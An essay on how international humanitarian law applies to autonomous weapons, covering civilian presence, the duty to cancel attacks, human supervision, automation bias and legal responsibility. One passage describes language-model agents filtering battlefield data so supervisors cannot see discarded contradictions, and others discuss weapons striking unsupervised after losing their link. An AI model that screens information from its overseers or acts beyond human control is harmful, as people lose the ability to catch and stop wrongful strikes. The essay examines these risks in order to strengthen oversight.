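The ICRC's strictest condition and the rule of holding fire both require someone or something to establish that no civilians are present. Recent wars show how hard this can be on land. In October 2023 Israel told the population of northern Gaza, more than a million people, to move south. Weeks later, United Nations and American officials estimated that several hundred thousand were still there. Avdiivka, a Ukrainian town, had some 30,000 people before the full-scale invasion. In early 2024, after months of bombardment and shortly before Russian forces captured the town, Ukrainian officials said that around 900 civilians remained.

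Some of those who stay are too old or ill to travel, and others have nowhere to go or don't want to leave their homes. They remain civilians even after a warning or an evacuation order. They tend to be in cellars, where drones and munitions are unlikely to detect them. A commander who assumed such a town was empty because of an evacuation order would be wrong, and after these wars could hardly claim that the mistake was unforeseeable.

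Zając's confidence about aerial targets needs a qualification too. In December 2024 an Azerbaijan Airlines passenger jet crashed in Kazakhstan after trying to land in the Russian city of Grozny, and 38 people died. In October 2025 President Vladimir Putin acknowledged that Russian air-defence missiles had exploded near the aircraft while Russia was responding to Ukrainian drones. Nobody has shown that an autonomous weapon was responsible, but the case shows that airliners may be flying where air defences are firing.

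A weapon could avoid many such accidents by attacking only objects that fly like missiles, since an airliner can't match their speed. Phalanx is safer than a wide-area air-defence system partly for this reason, and partly because it fires only at what comes close to the ship. These two limits matter more to its safety than the absence of other aircraft. Speed alone would be a poor safeguard for a weapon that attacks slow drones, because they are harder to tell apart from light aircraft.

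The condition is easiest to meet where an armed force controls who can enter, as with a guarded depot, or where people can see the whole area for the short time the weapon is active. A stretch of open sea around a warship may qualify for several minutes, and a watched desert valley for perhaps half an hour. A commander can say that few civilians are likely to be present, but not that there are none, in a populated district or during a two-hour search beyond the attacker's own surveillance. If such a search goes ahead at all, someone needs to keep watching the area and be able to call off the munition when people appear.

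## Supervision and stopping an attack in real time

Calling off a munition when people appear is a legal duty as well as a sensible precaution. Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection (as a field hospital does), or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Cancelling an attack means giving it up, whereas an attacker who suspends one may resume it later, for example when a bus has left the bridge.

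The duty arises only when something "becomes apparent", so an attacker who had no way of learning about the bus has not breached it. But attackers can't escape the duty by choosing not to look, because they must keep collecting information during the attack as far as feasible. The customary rule, as the ICRC states it, requires attackers to do everything feasible to stop the attack, while the treaty provision doesn't mention feasibility. This probably makes little difference, since no rule can oblige people to do the impossible.

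Suppose forty minutes after the launch in the radar case, a reconnaissance unit reports that medics have set up a first-aid post beside one of the radars. If the operator has a working link to the munition, they must use it to end the search or exclude that radar. If the munition has no receiver, the operator cannot prevent a strike there, even though they know it may be unlawful.

### Whether the weapon has to be stoppable

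On a narrow reading, the operator without a link has done nothing wrong at that moment, because the duty binds only those who can still act. On a broader reading, attackers must keep the means to stop an attack until it is over, because the duty would mean little if they could avoid it by choosing weapons that nobody can stop. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), published by the United Nations' disarmament research institute, reports that many disagreements about how the law applies to autonomous weapons are older disagreements that these weapons amplify. The disagreement over this duty could have arisen with any weapon that its user cannot recall.

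Artillery supports the narrow reading. A shell fired at a target 20 kilometres away takes roughly a minute to arrive, and nobody can call it back. If a bus drives up to the target during that minute, the gunners have not broken the law, provided they could not reasonably have foreseen its arrival. No army treats the inability to recall a shell as making artillery unlawful. The duty still matters because gunners usually fire many shells, and an observer who sees the bus must have them stop before the next one.

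The comparison with a shell is less helpful for a munition that searches for ninety minutes. In the earlier model, civilians had a 2 per cent chance of entering an empty area in any ten-minute period. At that rate, their chance of arriving is about 0.2 per cent during the shell's one minute in the air and about 17 per cent during a ninety-minute search. The gunners also knew where the shell would land and could have checked that place just before firing.

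The broad reading would outlaw ordinary artillery, so it can't be right as it stands. The narrow reading correctly describes the duty to cancel, but if no other rule applied, an army could reduce its obligations by buying weapons without radios. The ICRC's argument depends on another rule in Article 57, which governs the choice of weapons.

### Choosing a weapon that can be stopped

In the ICRC's view, using an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker for failing to take a precaution, even if the weapon strikes too fast for its user to intervene. The attacker may have to use another weapon if that is feasible and would let a person intervene or leave time to warn civilians. Likewise, an attacker choosing between two autonomous weapons may have to use the one that people can quickly deactivate.

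Some armed forces face this choice. Israel Aerospace Industries makes both Harpy and a related munition, Harop, which sends video to an operator who can break off the attack. On the ICRC's reasoning, an army that has both may have to use Harop when the radars could be near houses. It could still use Harpy over an empty desert, where an operator's final check would be unlikely to save anyone.

The argument is persuasive because it moves the question to a moment when the attacker still has a choice. It also explains why artillery remains lawful without making every weapon acceptable, since gunners too must consider whether a weapon they could stop would do the job with less danger to civilians. But it does not create an absolute right to have a human on the link. The other weapon must be available, and the chance to intervene must reduce the expected harm, which a camera on a munition does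 not do if nobody watches it.

The ICRC goes further on design, concluding from the duty to cancel an attack that people must be able to monitor an autonomous weapon, intervene and deactivate it in time. Yet in its proposed treaty rules, it asks for this only "to the maximum extent feasible". The softer wording is easier to defend as a statement of present law, which regulates how an attacker chooses among the weapons it has. A treaty could also require states to ensure that the weapons they buy have built-in means of intervention.

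### Speed, jamming and danger to one's own side

Commanders can reply that human supervision has drawbacks, and that military considerations legally count in deciding what is feasible. A person may be too slow to stop an incoming missile. An enemy may jam the radio link, making a weapon that needs a human signal useless when it reaches the target. The link can also endanger the people who use it, because radio transmissions reveal their location. In Ukraine, both sides hunt for drone operators, partly by tracing their signals.

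The point about speed is decisive for a ship under missile attack, but weak for most searches. When an air force sends munitions to look for radars, it sets the pace, and a radar that stays in place for half an hour will still be there after a thirty-second check. Speed matters more if the radar transmits for only twenty seconds and then moves. Even then, the attacker would have to show that it could not wait for the next opportunity to destroy the radar.

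Jamming is a more serious difficulty, because armies often expect it where they want to attack. Schmitt and Thurnher accept that launch is then probably the last chance to judge. If so, the commander has a reason to choose a smaller area or a shorter search, and sometimes not to launch. But a weapon does not always need autonomy to work despite jamming. Both armies in Ukraine use small drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries video and commands without a radio signal. The cable limits the range and can snag or break, so it would not suit a munition that travels hundreds of miles.

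An attacker may weigh the danger to its operators but can't treat it as overriding. An army that could move its operators farther from the front, or use relay aircraft, would have to consider doing so before it gave up supervision in a populated area. The case for autonomy is much stronger if the only alternative is to send pilots over working air defences.

### What a supervisor can do

"Supervision" can mean that a person must approve each strike, can watch and veto strikes, or can only end the mission. A weapon that needs approval for each strike is not autonomous in the sense used here, but some weapons can switch between modes.

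| | Approving each strike | Watching with a veto | Ending the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the person does nothing | No strike | The strike goes ahead | The search continues, and so do any strikes |
| What the person needs to know | What this target is, and who is near it | The same, and that a strike is about to happen | Whether the area or the wider situation has changed |
| Time needed | Enough to examine the target | Enough to notice, judge and react before impact | Enough to hear the news and send an order |
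| Mistakes it can prevent | A wrong target or too many civilians at that place | The same, if the person notices in time | Continued strikes after a ceasefire, a troop movement or an influx of civilians |

Approval and veto may look alike on a screen, but they have opposite results when the supervisor is distracted or undecided. Suppose an operator sees an unclear image of a lorry with a mast and can't decide within ten seconds whether it is a radar. If the weapon needs approval to attack, the lorry is spared, but if the operator only has a veto, the weapon destroys the lorry unless the operator is confident enough to use it.

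Ending a mission requires much less information than judging individual targets. An operator who hears that refugees are approaching can recall the munition without seeing any target. The recall order is only a few dozen bits, and sending it slowly and repeatedly makes it much harder to jam than video, which may need millions of bits a second. So a commander may still be able to call off the search when nobody can examine individual targets. But this power doesn't help when the weapon has mistaken a lorry for a radar and will hit it in eight seconds.

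### How little time there may be

A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 5 kilometres in about 17 seconds. If a ship's radar detects ten such missiles together at that distance, an operator has about 1.7 seconds for each. If the system needs three seconds to identify what is approaching, and the gun must destroy each missile at least a kilometre away to keep debris off the ship, the operator has only about ten seconds to decide on a single missile, or about one second each for ten.

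The next table gives the full time until impact, before any such deductions.

| Approaching object | Speed | Detected at | Time until impact | Time for each of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast missile | 900 m/s | 5 km | 5.6 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| Slower missile | 300 m/s | 5 km | 17 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| The same missile, seen earlier | 300 m/s | 20 km | 67 seconds | 6.7 seconds |
| Propeller-driven drone | 50 m/s | 5 km | 100 seconds | 10 seconds |

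Nobody can make ten separate legal judgements in ten seconds. The crew can still decide whether the gun should be in automatic mode, and can use a single switch to make it hold fire if a friendly helicopter enters the area. These controls are usually enough against missiles over open sea. Slow drones are harder to identify, but they give the crew more time.

Attackers can create a similar shortage of attention by giving one person too many weapons to watch. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and military operations, describes how developers are trying to let each person supervise more aircraft. According to the paper, American rules for small civil drones bar one person from flying more than one at a time without a waiver. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, says military drones usually have at least one operator each. Its CODE programme had one commander supervise several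 cooperating aircraft, and another DARPA programme considered teams of up to 250 robots. The aircraft take over flying and coordination, while the human sets the aim and constraints, handles exceptions and gives authorisation.

One person can set a course for many aircraft, but checking targets is no quicker when the aircraft steer themselves. In a hypothetical operation, one operator watches ten munitions. Each finds a possible target about every thirty minutes, at random, and the operator needs a minute to check it. The operator is busy a third of the time on average, but during any one check there is about a one-in-four chance that another munition will find a possible target. If the munitions need approval to strike, the second one must wait until the operator is free. If the operator can only veto strikes and the munition strikes within a minute, it may do so before anyone has looked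 at the target.

### What happened with Patriot and the Vincennes

Formal human control did not prevent two fatal errors during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, and the equipment that should have identified it as friendly was not working. A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had been trained to react quickly and to trust the system. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

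Ten days later, a Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. An advisory panel to the US Department of Defense later noted that Patriot units had engaged nine ballistic missiles during a campaign in which coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. Trusting the system was dangerous because friendly flights far outnumbered missiles. If it mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. A crew that approved every alarm would not make the system any more accurate.

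The opposite error killed far more people on 3 July 1988, when the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz. All 290 people on board died. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and it fired about seven minutes after the airliner had taken off. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The US Navy's investigation gave a slightly different account, in which the system's records showed a climbing aircraft sending a civilian transponder code, while members of the crew reported a descending fighter.

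On either account, better use of the machine's data might have saved the passengers, so the case is a strong reason not to assume that a human decision is safer. It does not show that Aegis should have decided alone. The crew needed a display that made the climb and the civilian code hard to overlook, and someone with time to question the reports.

### How people respond to automated advice

Kahn and colleagues tested both kinds of error in an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice that they were told came from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change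 their answer. Some of the advice was deliberately wrong.

In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer on an algorithm's advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials and the public in 9.0 per cent, counting trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after allowing for differences between the groups. Cadets changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5 per cent of trials) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6 per cent).

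This is encouraging evidence that trained people don't simply obey a machine, but it can't establish that military training caused the difference. The cadets were better at the task from the start, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right. The public got 52 per cent, little better than guessing between two answers. The cadets also knew more about AI and took the test three years after the public did. The statistical comparison adjusted for practice scores and AI background, but other differences may remain.

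The researchers also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent. This is doubtful evidence of a widespread reluctance to trust good advice, because the researchers seem to have included trials in which a cadet had already given the correct answer and had no reason to change it. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and an algorithm as adviser in four of the nine conditions, one would expect about 524 trials with an algorithm's advice in total, close to the 516 the researchers counted.

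For autonomous weapons, the bigger limitation is that the experiment covered people who act on bad advice, not people who fail to act when the system gives no warning. A supervisor with a veto is most likely to fail in the second way. In earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite, people made more errors of over-reliance when automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. If the same holds for weapons, supervisors may be least prepared to catch an error by a munition that is right 999 times in 1,000.

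Evidence from war is harder to interpret. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, repeats reports that officers took as little as twenty seconds to approve a target proposed by the Israeli system Lavender, mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic. Kahn and colleagues think the claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably incorrect, and attribute the system's use to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted. It remains unclear how quickly officers worked, but twenty seconds could not be enough to question a classification whose basis the officer had never seen.

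More time would not help a supervisor if software has already filtered the information they see. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that this will happen if armed forces let agents based on large language models combine battlefield data. Such an agent could decide which sensors to trust, send a drone for more information and settle contradictions between reports before a person sees anything. She concludes that human judgement at that stage becomes ineffectual, though she acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces have adopted such agents. Her argument is weaker where the operator can open the original images and see what the agent discarded. But a supervisor who sees only a single combined map, with no sign that any report contradicted it, can't know what to question.

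Experimenters can also deliberately offer a choice that is only nominal. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of moral responsibility, had participants watch drones in flight. When something went wrong, they had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject all the options. In the last trial, every action led to a crash, although some looked plausible. An operator who gets a weapon's alert only after it is too late to divert the weapon is in much the same position, even if the screen still shows an "abort" button.

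### When the link is lost

Engineers have shown that drones can carry on without their operators. *GURU* recounts that DARPA's CODE trials included flights with communications offline and satellite navigation unavailable. The trials did not establish how well such aircraft would choose targets in a war.

In the best-known claim from a real war, a United Nations panel of experts reported in 2021 that government-allied forces in Libya had used weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2 drone against retreating troops in 2020, and that these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not document any strike in which a drone chose its target alone, and the manufacturer has denied that the drone attacks without an operator's command. The report strongly suggests that the panel was concerned about this capability, but it is weak evidence of what happened in any one attack.

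A narrower use in Ukraine is much better documented. An operator picks a target on a video screen, and software on the drone keeps following it if jamming cuts the link on the final approach. Under the ICRC's definition, locking on to a target that a person has chosen does not make a weapon autonomous. But once the link is cut, the operator can no longer fulfil the duty to cancel the attack if circumstances change, just as a gun crew cannot call back an artillery shell. At 30 metres a second, the drone covers the last 600 metres in twenty seconds, and during that time the operator cannot see a child run up to the target vehicle or turn the drone away.

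Developers and officials have described drones that search for targets themselves after losing contact, but there is little public evidence that any particular strike was carried out this way. Wreckage rarely shows whether a person chose the target, and armies have reasons both to exaggerate and to conceal what their drones can do.

Someone has to choose before launch how a weapon is designed to behave if it loses its link to the operator. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on drone swarms in civil emergencies, includes this among the questions to settle, along with whether operators can always see and stop a shift to greater autonomy. A munition could complete a strike that a person has already approved, continue to search but hold fire, fly to a safe area, or go on selecting and striking targets. Under the last option, a supervised weapon becomes unsupervised whenever the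 enemy jams its link. This option should be acceptable only if the commander has assessed the whole remaining search on the assumption that nobody would be supervising it.

If a weapon holds fire when its link is jammed, an enemy could protect its radars with a jammer. The same is true of any weapon that an operator flies by radio, and armies still use those. Near a town, a commander can reasonably accept losing some attacks to jamming in order to keep the check they relied on, but they may not need to do so over an empty stretch of sea.

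### Where a decision in real time makes a difference

A human decision just before the strike is most justified when the weapon is searching over land where civilians may be present and the target is not about to escape. A last look can show a person something nobody could have known at launch, such as that the lorry beside the radar is full of people. In this situation, the weapon should wait for approval. Giving the operator a veto instead would be adequate only if the operator had time to examine every target and reliably did so.

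Air defence in shared airspace also requires a human decision when the approaching object is slow or its identity is uncertain. Crews need access to flight plans and other units' radar pictures, because looking longer at a mislabelled symbol won't correct it. The Patriot cases suggest separating the modes, so that a crew can leave the system automatic against ballistic missiles without letting it automatically engage ambiguous aircraft tracks. This works only if the system can distinguish missiles from aircraft, which it failed to do with the F/A-18.

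When a volley of fast missiles is approaching a ship, requiring the crew to approve each shot would be a formality at best and could lose the ship. The crew instead decides when to switch the gun to automatic and when to switch it off. A munition that attacks radars in a desert watched by drones needs someone who can end the mission if the drones find people, but requiring approval for each strike on a radar would add little.

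Where supervision matters, designers can make it more than a formality. Research that Kahn and colleagues summarise supports displays that encourage people to check the advice for themselves. In the radar case, the display would show an image of the surroundings, the time it was taken and any evidence against the match, instead of a green box with a percentage. Commanders can also limit the number of munitions per operator, so that operators seldom have to attend to two targets at once, and have the weapon hold fire if the operator doesn't answer.

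An army can test how well supervisors stop wrong strikes by planting errors in exercises. If they stop 20 of 50 planted errors, the veto catches 40 per cent of mistakes. At that rate, it would reduce the 4 per cent chance of hitting a civilian vehicle in the earlier open-country example to about 2.4 per cent. Limiting the weapon's search to a quarter of the area and a quarter of the time reduced that chance to 0.25 per cent without a supervisor.

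## Who is answerable for compliance

Someone must still answer for a wrong strike when a supervisor fails to stop it or when nobody was supervising. Under all three views on delegation, the weapon cannot be answerable, because the legal duties stay with people and with the states or armed groups they act for.

A machine can therefore perform a task without taking over the legal duty behind it. If a commander verifies targets with software that isn't good enough, the commander, not the software, may have broken the law.

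In *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, Saxon (2016) points out that the treaties assume that fighters and commanders are human. The First Geneva Convention, for example, covers militias that are "commanded by a person responsible for his subordinates". There is also a practical reason to hold people responsible, since legal duties influence those who can understand a rule, decide to follow it and face consequences if they don't. A court can't deter a munition or make it compensate a family, and the International Criminal Court can try only natural persons. The experts whom Bruun and colleagues consulted gave this as one reason why people may rely on autonomous weapons only within limits. The draft text under discussion in Geneva also rules out transferring responsibility to machines. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots welcomed this in its *Statement on Box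 V* (2026).

A state is responsible for what its forces do. Individuals are responsible for war crimes they commit or assist, and superiors for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes.

### The state

The main rules on state responsibility are in articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. According to SIPRI's *Retaining Human Responsibility in Development and Use of AWS* (2022), lawyers widely regard the articles as reflecting customary law, though they are not binding as a treaty. A state is responsible if an act or omission breaches one of its international obligations and is attributable to it. What soldiers do is attributable to their state even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. A state that is responsible for a breach must end it, make full reparation and, if the circumstances require, offer assurances that it won't happen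 again.

These rules do not generally require anyone to be at fault, but the rule that was broken may. Additional Protocol I says that civilians "shall not be the object of attack", and some lawyers think this covers only deliberate attacks. On that reading, civilians are not the object of attack when a munition hits a bus because it mistook the bus for a rocket launcher. The state could still be responsible if its forces failed to take feasible precautions, or if they were reckless about what the munition would hit, because the attack might then be indiscriminate.

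States also disagree about malfunctions. The United States holds that unintended harm to civilians from an accident or a malfunction "is not a violation of IHL as such". Switzerland holds that states remain responsible for unlawful acts and the resulting harm, including when a malfunction causes them. The positions conflict less than they seem to, because Switzerland refers to unlawful acts, and the words "as such" do not rule out an earlier breach. A state that launches a munition without testing it has failed to take precautions, even if the malfunction was an accident.

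Some obligations apply long before an attack. States must train their forces in the law and provide them with legal advisers, and those that have joined the Protocol must also review new weapons. In theory, a state is responsible if it fails to do any of this. But SIPRI notes that other states rarely complain unless an unlawful attack follows, since until then nobody has been injured. Outsiders would also find it hard to detect a failure, because states don't have to publish their reviews.

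### War crimes and the required state of mind

An individual commits a war crime only if their conduct seriously violates IHL, is connected with an armed conflict and meets the required mental element. For disproportionate attacks, the most important definition is in Article 8(2)(b)(iv) of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the ICC. In simplified form, a prosecutor has to prove that:

1. the accused intentionally launched an attack during an international armed conflict;
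2. the attack was one that would cause civilian death, injury or damage clearly excessive in relation to the concrete and direct overall military advantage anticipated;
3. the accused knew that it would cause harm on that scale.

The Rome Statute's definition of the crime of launching a disproportionate attack includes the words "clearly" and "overall", which do not appear in the proportionality rule itself, so an attack can break the rule without being a crime under the Statute. But the prosecutor doesn't have to show that anyone died. The Statute has no equivalent crime for wars between a state and an armed group.

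The third element is the hardest to prove when the weapon is autonomous. Suppose a commander knows that a munition has a one-in-five chance of striking a crowded bus, has no target that would justify the risk, and launches it anyway. This is recklessness, or knowingly taking an unjustified risk. But under Article 30 of the Statute, a person intends a consequence only if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. SIPRI reports that many scholars therefore think recklessness is generally excluded. Some argue that the word "intentionally" in Article 8 could also cover a person who foresees a result and accepts it. That argument is weaker for disproportionate attacks than for attacks on civilians, because the definition of a disproportionate attack also requires the accused to know that the attack *will* cause the harm.

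Additional Protocol I covers more conduct in some cases. It requires the attacker to have acted "wilfully", which the ICRC's commentary and the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia take to include recklessness but not ordinary negligence. This broader standard matters mainly when a weapon strikes civilians directly, because the Protocol's definition of a disproportionate attack also requires knowledge that the harm will be excessive. The attack must also have caused death or serious injury, so a prosecutor has to link the weapon's behaviour to the victims, which may be difficult if nobody can reconstruct why it fired.

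The distinction between risk and knowledge is harder to apply when a commander orders many launches. A commander who orders a hundred launches, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of hitting a bus, can be more than 99 per cent sure that at least one will. If the hundred launches are one attack, the commander knew that the attack would hit a bus, but if each launch is a separate attack, the commander knew only that each had a 5 per cent chance of doing so. Whether there was a crime could therefore depend on how much one attack includes, which is disputed.

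Delegating the assessment could also give commanders a legal defence. A footnote in the ICC's *Elements of Crimes*, a document that helps judges interpret the Statute, requires the accused to have made the value judgement that the harm would be clearly excessive. A commander who left the weighing to software could argue that they never made this judgement. A court might reject the argument, because the footnote also requires the judgement to be evaluated on the information available to the accused. But the defence would be much harder to raise if armed forces required a named person to assess proportionality before launch and record the reasons.

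### Superiors and subordinates

A commander who orders an unlawful attack is directly responsible for it. Command responsibility instead punishes a failure to control others. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is criminally responsible for a crime committed by forces under their effective command and control if the commander knew or should have known about it and did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it, stop it or have it investigated.

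Some lawyers see command responsibility as a solution for autonomous weapons because "should have known" is a much lower requirement than intent. A few go further and treat the weapon as a subordinate, but this doesn't work because a weapon can't have the state of mind that a crime requires, and a commander can't meaningfully punish it. Saxon also quotes the Protocol's rule on commanders, which refers to "subordinates or other persons under his control".

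Command responsibility arises only if a human subordinate has committed a crime. If an operator launches a munition in good faith and it hits a bus, the operator has committed no crime, so there was none for the commander to prevent. SIPRI cites writers who would consider a commander negligent for failing to install an available update that would have made a weapon more accurate. That seems fair, but such negligence alone doesn't satisfy Article 28. The doctrine is more useful when a commander learns that operators are switching off a safeguard and does nothing, provided that the operators' conduct is itself a crime.

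### From the reviewer to the operator

Four people, or groups of people, make most of the decisions that determine what an autonomous weapon will hit.

| | What they decide | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Legal reviewer | Whether the weapon may enter service, and under what restrictions | How it behaves in its normal or expected use, and how it fails |
| Developer | What the target profile contains and, often, how close a match must be | What the legal category covers, and where the armed forces expect to use the weapon |
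| Commander | Whether to use it in this attack, and the limits on targets, area and time | Its restrictions and typical errors, and what is likely to be in the area |
| Operator | Whether the settings are right for this launch, and when to stop the weapon | The commander's limits, the latest information about the area, and how to intervene |

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The ICRC concludes that a reviewer must be able to understand, predict and explain how an autonomous weapon works. But states have agreed on few if any standards for such reviews. For example, no rule specifies whether a weapon that misidentifies its target 5 per cent of the time is indiscriminate by nature. A reviewer can often avoid the question by approving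 the weapon only for certain places, such as the open sea.

The weapon's manual should include these restrictions. If a commander uses the weapon in a way that the manual rules out, a prosecutor can cite this as evidence of what the commander knew or intended.

Developers make choices with legal consequences, but they can rarely be held criminally liable for them. The most suitable charge is probably assisting a war crime, for which the Rome Statute requires that the person acted "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. An engineer who carelessly sets a low threshold has no such purpose. The engineer may also have done the work years before the war, which makes the necessary connection with an armed conflict hard to prove. Dozens of people in several companies may have shared the work. A private developer's conduct is attributable to the state only in certain cases, for example if the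 developer acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Even when the conduct isn't attributable, the state is responsible for any failure to properly review what it bought.

Lawyers disagree about how much a commander has to understand. Some think the complexity of these weapons calls for more technical knowledge, while others think it is enough to know the effects the weapon will have in a particular attack. The second view is more realistic, as long as "effects" includes typical mistakes. A commander needs to know that the weapon confuses buses with rocket launchers, but not how its neural network processes an image. SIPRI accepts that users may assume that people involved earlier, such as those who tested the weapon, acted in good faith. That assumption is no longer reasonable once the commander has seen evidence against it.

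It is uncertain whether an operator who breaches the duty to cancel an unlawful attack commits a war crime. Additional Protocol I requires states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act when there was a duty to act, but the states negotiating the Rome Statute could not agree on a general provision about omissions. Failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, though it may help prove that the attacker meant to hit civilians.

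An attack can be unlawful even if everyone in the chain acts reasonably. For example, a developer may choose a threshold that is safe in open country and assume that commanders will adjust it elsewhere, while a commander near a town leaves it unchanged, assuming the developer chose it with towns in mind. Some experts would make one person, normally the commander, responsible for all the legal judgements. Others think everyone in the chain shares responsibility for compliance. The first approach makes it clear whom to ask, but it is fair only if the commander received the information needed to answer. Armed forces could combine the two by recording who chose each setting and for what conditions, and by requiring the commander to confirm that those conditions apply.

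### When a learning weapon needs a new review

The ICRC considers a new review necessary whenever a change in a weapon's functioning affects how it selects or engages targets, whether engineers made the change or the software learned it. For example, retraining the software to recognise launchers under camouflage nets requires a new review. An update that only improves navigation presumably would not, unless it lets the weapon search in places that the first review did not consider.

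A new version still needs the review even if it performs better on average. Suppose the old version mistakes 10 in 1,000 civilian vehicles for launchers, all of them crane lorries, and the new version mistakes only 5 in 1,000, all of them buses. The new version makes half as many errors, but each one could kill thirty people instead of one or two. Without the review, a commander who has learned to keep the weapon away from building sites would not know to avoid bus routes.

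SIPRI says that weapons that keep learning after launch may need continuous review, and that some states have declared they would never deploy such weapons. Nobody can review a weapon in mid-flight, so it is simpler to collect data during each mission and have engineers retrain the software afterwards. The reviewer then always has a fixed version to examine.

### A strike on a bus

In a hypothetical case, an air force sends a munition to find mobile rocket launchers along a mountain road. The munition, whose software recognises targets in camera images, strikes a bus and kills thirty passengers. Who is answerable depends on what people knew and did beforehand, as three versions of the case show.

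In the first version, tests had shown that the software often mistakes buses with roof racks for launchers, and the reviewer had approved the munition only for roads without civilian traffic. The commander knew this and still launched it over a road with an hourly bus service. The state is responsible because its forces failed to take an obvious precaution and probably carried out an indiscriminate attack. If the commander was practically certain that the munition would hit a bus, a court could find intent even though the commander hoped to destroy a launcher. If the chance was one in five, the commander was reckless and may have committed a war crime under Additional Protocol I, but the ICC probably could not punish it. The commander's own state could also bring charges under its criminal or military law.

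The result changes if the developer hid the test results. The commander then had no reason to doubt the munition and committed no crime. This also protects the developer from a charge of assisting a crime, and a war crimes prosecution would almost certainly fail unless the developer wanted civilians to die. A national court might convict the developer of fraud or manslaughter, and the state would have to explain why its reviewer relied on the developer's figures.

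In the second version, soldiers had closed the road, drones had watched it for an hour, and the commander limited the search to fifteen minutes. Ten minutes after launch, a landslide on another road forced a bus driver to turn onto this one, and the munition struck before anyone knew the bus was there. The commander's judgement was reasonable when it was made. Nobody committed a crime, and the state has probably not broken the law of war. But suppose the drone crew saw the bus three minutes before the strike, and the operator could have called off the munition and did not. The state would then have breached the duty to cancel the attack. The operator's criminal liability would be uncertain because the failure was an omission, and it would also depend on whether the operator ignored the warning or misunderstood it.

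In the third version, the munition had passed thousands of tests in similar terrain. It struck because low sun reflecting off the bus's windows triggered a fault that no competent tester would have looked for. No individual is criminally responsible, since intent and knowledge both require foresight. On the American view, the state has not violated IHL either, and the Swiss position doesn't clearly lead to a different result.

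This conclusion holds only for the first bus. Once the air force knows that the munition struck a bus and can't explain why, a further mistake is foreseeable. If it launches more of the same munitions over roads with civilian traffic the next day, the case begins to resemble the first version. The air force must find out what went wrong, or keep the munition away from such roads until it does.

SIPRI mentions a theory that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems if they operate for long enough. This theory makes the third version less exceptional. A commander who accepts it foresees that some munition will one day hit something by accident. That foresight is too vague to convict anyone, because the same is true of every weapon, but it is a good reason for a state to set aside money for the victims.

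### Whether a gap remains

Critics of autonomous weapons argue that cases like the second and third versions leave a "responsibility gap", in which civilians die unlawfully or needlessly and nobody answers for it. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) attributes the gap to decisions being divided among developers, operators and the machine. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* analyses the obstacles to accountability in criminal and civil law, and adds that even a successful claim might not deter future harm or give victims a sense that someone had been punished.

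The usual reply is that a person chose to use the weapon. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) considers this person a better candidate for blame than the tool, but concedes that blaming that person may seem unfair when the machine does something unpredictable. Both points are sound. In the bus case, blaming the commander is fair if the commander knew about the defect, but unfair if nobody could have known.

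The gap in accountability is also older than autonomous weapons. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. People made every decision in the attack, and the crew had mistaken the hospital for another building. The American military inquiry found that some of those involved had violated the law of armed conflict, but that this was not a war crime because they had not intended to strike a hospital. Sixteen people received disciplinary or administrative penalties, and none faced criminal charges. Autonomous weapons could make such cases more common, because their users know less about each target and more people contribute to each strike.

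One reply is that the state remains responsible. Boutin's *State Responsibility in Relation to Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* argues that state responsibility is especially important for military AI because people develop, regulate and deploy it mainly within state structures. A court can also hold a state responsible without deciding which engineer or officer made the mistake. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights found Russia responsible for the destruction of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, which killed 298 people. The case involved a human crew rather than an autonomous weapon, but the judges did not need to establish exactly who had fired the missile. They thought the crew had most likely mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft, and they found Russia responsible partly because nobody had taken measures to identify the target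 properly.

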